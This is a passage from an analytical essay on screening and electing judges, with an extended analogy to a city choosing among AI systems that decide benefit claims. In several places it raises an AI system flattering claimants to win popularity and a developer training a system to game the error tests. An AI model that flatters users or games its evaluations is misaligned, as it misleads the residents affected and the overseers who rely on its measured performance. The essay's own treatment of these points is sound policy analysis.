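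México Evalúa proposes a stricter screen for 2028. Applicants who met the legal requirements would be scored on an exam of legal knowledge (70 per cent), professional experience (15 per cent), academic merit (10 per cent), and honesty and reputation (5 per cent). A young lawyer who scored 90 out of 100 on the exam, 20 for experience, 50 for academic merit and 100 for honesty and reputation would total 76. She would rank above a veteran judge who scored 65, 100, 70 and 100 on the same measures, for a total of 72.5.

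An exam is easier to mark consistently than a CV, but it cannot show whether someone can run a hearing, which México Evalúa itself lists among the skills judges need. Integrity also counts for so little in the scoring that an applicant with no marks for honesty could still score 95, unless the first check, which covers good reputation, had already excluded them.

### Published evaluations

Officials can tell voters which candidates are weak instead of removing them from the ballot. Alaska, Arizona, Colorado, Missouri, New Mexico and Utah give voters official evaluations of judges who face retention elections, according to *Judicial Performance Evaluation* (2016). Dubofsky (2007), in *Judicial Performance Review*, called Colorado's system the most sophisticated in the country.

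Judges with bad performance reviews tend to get fewer votes, but usually still enough to keep their seats. The Denver television station 9NEWS found that Colorado judges rated unfit by reviewers still won 54 per cent of the vote on average, compared with about 70 per cent for all judges. More than 60 per cent of Colorado voters did not know that the reviews existed. In Utah, judges with higher scores get a larger share of "yes" votes, according to the Utah Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission's *2023 Report to the Community* (2023), but all 63 judges on the 2022 ballot kept their seats.

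A judge who behaves badly enough to get a poor review may also be in the news, so the review may not be why the judge loses votes. The director of Colorado's evaluation office, Kent Wagner, told Colorado Politics (2020) that judges get more "no" votes when their commission does not unanimously support them, but that it would be very hard to attribute the results to the recommendations alone. Some judges that year had also faced criticism on social media or from local parties.

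Evaluations may have more effect on who runs. In 2022 Colorado's voters removed one judge out of 135, while five others chose not to stand after seeing their evaluations, according to the Colorado Judicial Institute's *How are judges evaluated in Colorado*. Utah's law lets a judge leave quietly, because she receives her report at least 45 days before the deadline for declaring her candidacy, and it becomes public only after the deadline and only if she runs. Trent Nelson was a rare exception who stayed on the 2026 ballot despite a unanimous negative review.

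A good review does not guarantee that a judge will be retained either. Ohm (2026) reported in *Three Arizona judges poised for rare losses in retention elections* that, as of 10 November 2026, three judges were on course to lose although the state's commission had rated all of them favourably. Some political groups had sharply criticised the judges. Arizona has evaluated its judges since the 1990s (Berch and Bass, 2014, *Judicial Performance Review in Arizona*), so voters have had time to get used to the reviews. Those who rejected the commission's advice were not necessarily mistaken, because a competent judge may not share their values.

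The reviews may partly measure popularity. Utah's commission surveys lawyers, court staff and jurors, and expects judges to average at least 65 per cent in each category, such as legal ability and temperament. In *Judicial Performance Evaluation in Utah*, a preliminary study of the 2012 and 2014 surveys, Gill and Oganesyan (2015) found that answers about different qualities were so similar that the surveys could hardly separate a judge's legal ability from her manners. Female judges scored lower than male judges on some measures. No judge fell below the minimum in either year.

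An earlier version of Utah's system for evaluating judges relied mainly on lawyers' opinions, and judges complained that it was a popularity contest that "nice" judges won. The state has since added at least four volunteer observers for each judge, who visit the courtroom unannounced. They rate how fairly the judge treats people, which jurors and litigants can also see, but not whether the judge gets the law right.

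It also matters how a commission turns its members' opinions into a recommendation. One Colorado commission faulted Judge Milla Lishchuk for a slow docket and inappropriate behaviour in her courtroom, and split 3–3 on whether she met the standard. Colorado Politics (2024) reported that a tie counts as meeting the standard, so a voter who read only the recommendation would not have known the commission was divided.

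The city could avoid some of these problems by publishing error rates instead of opinions. It could also give the evaluation more weight in the vote. If Colorado's judges needed 60 per cent of the vote to stay, as judges in Illinois do, the average badly reviewed judge would lose and the average judge would keep their seat. But this threshold would also make it easier for a campaign to remove a good judge over one ruling. A fairer rule might require 60 per cent only from judges, or AI systems, that fail their evaluation.

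### Long terms and single terms

A longer term gives residents more time to learn whether a decision was right before they vote. In the earlier example, a mayor who values office ten times as much as the right decision stops pandering once residents have more than a 45 per cent chance of learning whether she was right to close the bridge. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of finding out each year. The chance that they know by election day is 36 per cent if the vote is two years away and 49 per cent if it is three. She will therefore close the bridge if she has three years left and leave it open if she has two. A ten-year term gives her more years without a reason to pander than a four-year term does, but she would still pander in the last two.

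The evidence from judges fits this fairly well. According to Gordon, at the start of their terms, Kansas judges in districts with partisan elections sentence much like those in retention districts, but the two groups differ more later. Pennsylvania's judges serve ten-year terms and still become harsher before a vote, so a long term does not remove this effect.

Limiting officials to a single term would remove their incentive to court voters. But it would also remove their fear of losing votes, and in Brazil, mayors who could not run again misused more public money than those who could. Voters would also lose the chance to remove an official whose values they reject. Gordon points out that if judges are too lenient between elections, holding elections more often would make them stricter and more consistent. The case for long terms therefore depends on the belief that judges make better decisions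 when no election is near.

A 15-year term for an AI system would leave the city with badly outdated software. Freezing the installed system for a shorter term offers much of the same protection, because the developer cannot adjust it to suit the next electorate, though it can still tune the version it plans to enter in the next election. If the city renewed the contract according to measured error rates, the developer would have less reason to make that version charming, but more reason to train it specifically for the tests used to measure errors.

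### Ratings taken after the results are known

System B is popular partly because it tells claimants that their claims look strong. Those with weak claims will be grateful if the city asks them to rate the system that afternoon, but if the city waits six months, they will rate it knowing that their claims failed.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS*, using AI systems that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Evaluators rated the advice after seeing a simulated outcome, such as what happened after a customer bought the recommended product. Systems trained on these ratings served users' goals substantially better than systems trained on immediate ratings, including in tests with people.

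Those outcomes were available immediately because a model had generated them. Real ones can take months, and by then many people will ignore a request for a rating. People may also rate a good decision badly because it went against them. Even after six months, a claimant the city wrongly paid will be delighted, and one it correctly refused will still be annoyed. For benefit claims, the city would learn more by having independent staff recheck a random sample of decisions. Delayed ratings work better for advice, because the people who receive it usually want it to be right.

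### Deliberation before the vote

The most direct way to find out what well-informed voters would want is to inform a group of voters and ask them. In 2010 Oregon brought together 24 voters, chosen to reflect the state's population, to study and discuss Measure 73 for five days. The measure proposed longer minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders and jail for repeat drunk drivers. The panel opposed it 21 to 3, and the state printed the panel's reasons in the official voters' pamphlet.

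Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues (2018) found in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* that people who read the panel's statement in a survey experiment became less likely to support the measure. It still passed with about 57 per cent of the vote. This suggests that many people would have voted differently after five days of study, though it does not prove the electorate wrong. Roberts and Edwards's newspaper experiment suggests the same.

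A panel this small can mislead by chance. If the public were evenly divided, about three panels in ten would split 15 to 9 or more unevenly, though a 21–3 split would be very rare. The choice of experts and briefing papers can also sway the result. In a vote on AI systems, the city should not let any candidate brief the panel, since even an accurate summary could leave out points that favour a rival.

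### Voting on values and testing performance

Residents know more than testers about how much they mind each kind of mistake, but less about how often each system makes it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system of government based on this division in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013). Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would decide which policies were likely to raise it. The city could use a test instead of a market to judge which AI system best fits residents' priorities.

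Suppose A's 4 mistakes in 100 claims are 3 wrongful refusals and 1 wrongful payment. C's 8 are 1 wrongful refusal and 7 wrongful payments, and B's 15 are 5 and 10. Residents vote on how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal. Call the answer w. The harm each system does is then:

- A: 3w + 1
- B: 5w + 10
- C: w + 7

A does the least harm if w is below 3, and C does if w is above 3. B loses whatever residents decide, because charm is not part of the calculation. This arrangement also protects residents from their own first impressions, since they never choose between products.

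Residents might still vote for whichever value of w helps the system they already like. The city could prevent this by holding the vote before it invites developers to compete. A harder problem is that some of what residents value cannot be expressed as a number. If voters approve only "be fair", the testers will decide what that means. The testers also choose the test claims, and if few of these involve incomplete papers, a system can score well while treating people with incomplete papers badly.

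### Whoever controls the screen controls the outcome

Testers, commissions and party committees can all decide an election before anyone votes. Suppose a committee's scores correlate 0.9 with loyalty to the governing party, and it rejects the bottom half of the applicants. Those who pass will be 0.72 standard deviations more loyal than the average applicant. The winner will be just as loyal, on average, if voters then choose for reasons unrelated to loyalty or if the winner is drawn by lot. Mexico's committees drew lots at the end of their 2025 screening, as IFIT's *Selección Judicial en México* (2026) describes, but one party controlled most of the screening before that.

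One reply is that abolishing the official screen would leave an unofficial one, because nobody can study hundreds of candidates and voters will rely on somebody's list. The people who wrote Mexico's printed guides did not have to give reasons or even their names, whereas an official screen can at least be public.

Another option is to divide control of the evaluating body. Utah's evaluation commission has 13 members. The governor and the state supreme court appoint four each, the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint two each, and the remaining member is a state official. No more than half of each appointer's choices may come from one party, so even a party that controlled every appointment could fill only six of those 12 seats. Sitting judges and legislators cannot serve, and terms are staggered. In 2026 the commission recommended keeping Justice Pohlman, according to Gehrke, while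 the state's dominant party was campaigning to remove her.

Colorado's commissions had no such party balance, and Dubofsky warned that they might threaten judges' independence. Even party balance may not be enough, since an appointer can choose friendly members of the other party. Gordon says it is unclear whether commissions in a polarised state would find the best candidates or just repeat the state's political fights. Mexico's reform of June 2026 created a commission to coordinate the three screening committees, but its members represent those committees.

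A screen's effect also depends on how many candidates it rejects. If the city's test removed only the worst fifth of systems, its gain would fall from 0.48 to 0.21. Limiting the party's committee to rejecting a fifth of applicants would likewise reduce its advantage in loyalty from 0.72 to 0.31. A strict screen is therefore worth having only where people have good reason to trust it. Elsewhere, a public warning is safer than a veto because voters can ignore a warning.

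AI systems allow a stronger safeguard than any of these, because other people can repeat the test. If the city rejects a system for getting 15 claims in 100 wrong, its developer can ask an independent laboratory to test it on the same claims. A rejected judge can't hear the same hundred trials again in front of another commission. The city would have to keep the claims secret until the test was over, so that developers could not train for them. It would then have to publish them with personal details removed and write new ones for the next vote.

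A government can also regain control after the vote. Mexico's elected judges answer to a disciplinary tribunal that can punish or remove them, and Nelson calls it an extra layer of government control over their decisions. In the city, an official who could not keep C off the ballot might change its instructions once it was installed, so that it refused incomplete claims. Residents would still see the same name on the screen, so someone outside the official's control would have to compare the running system with the version that won to catch the change.
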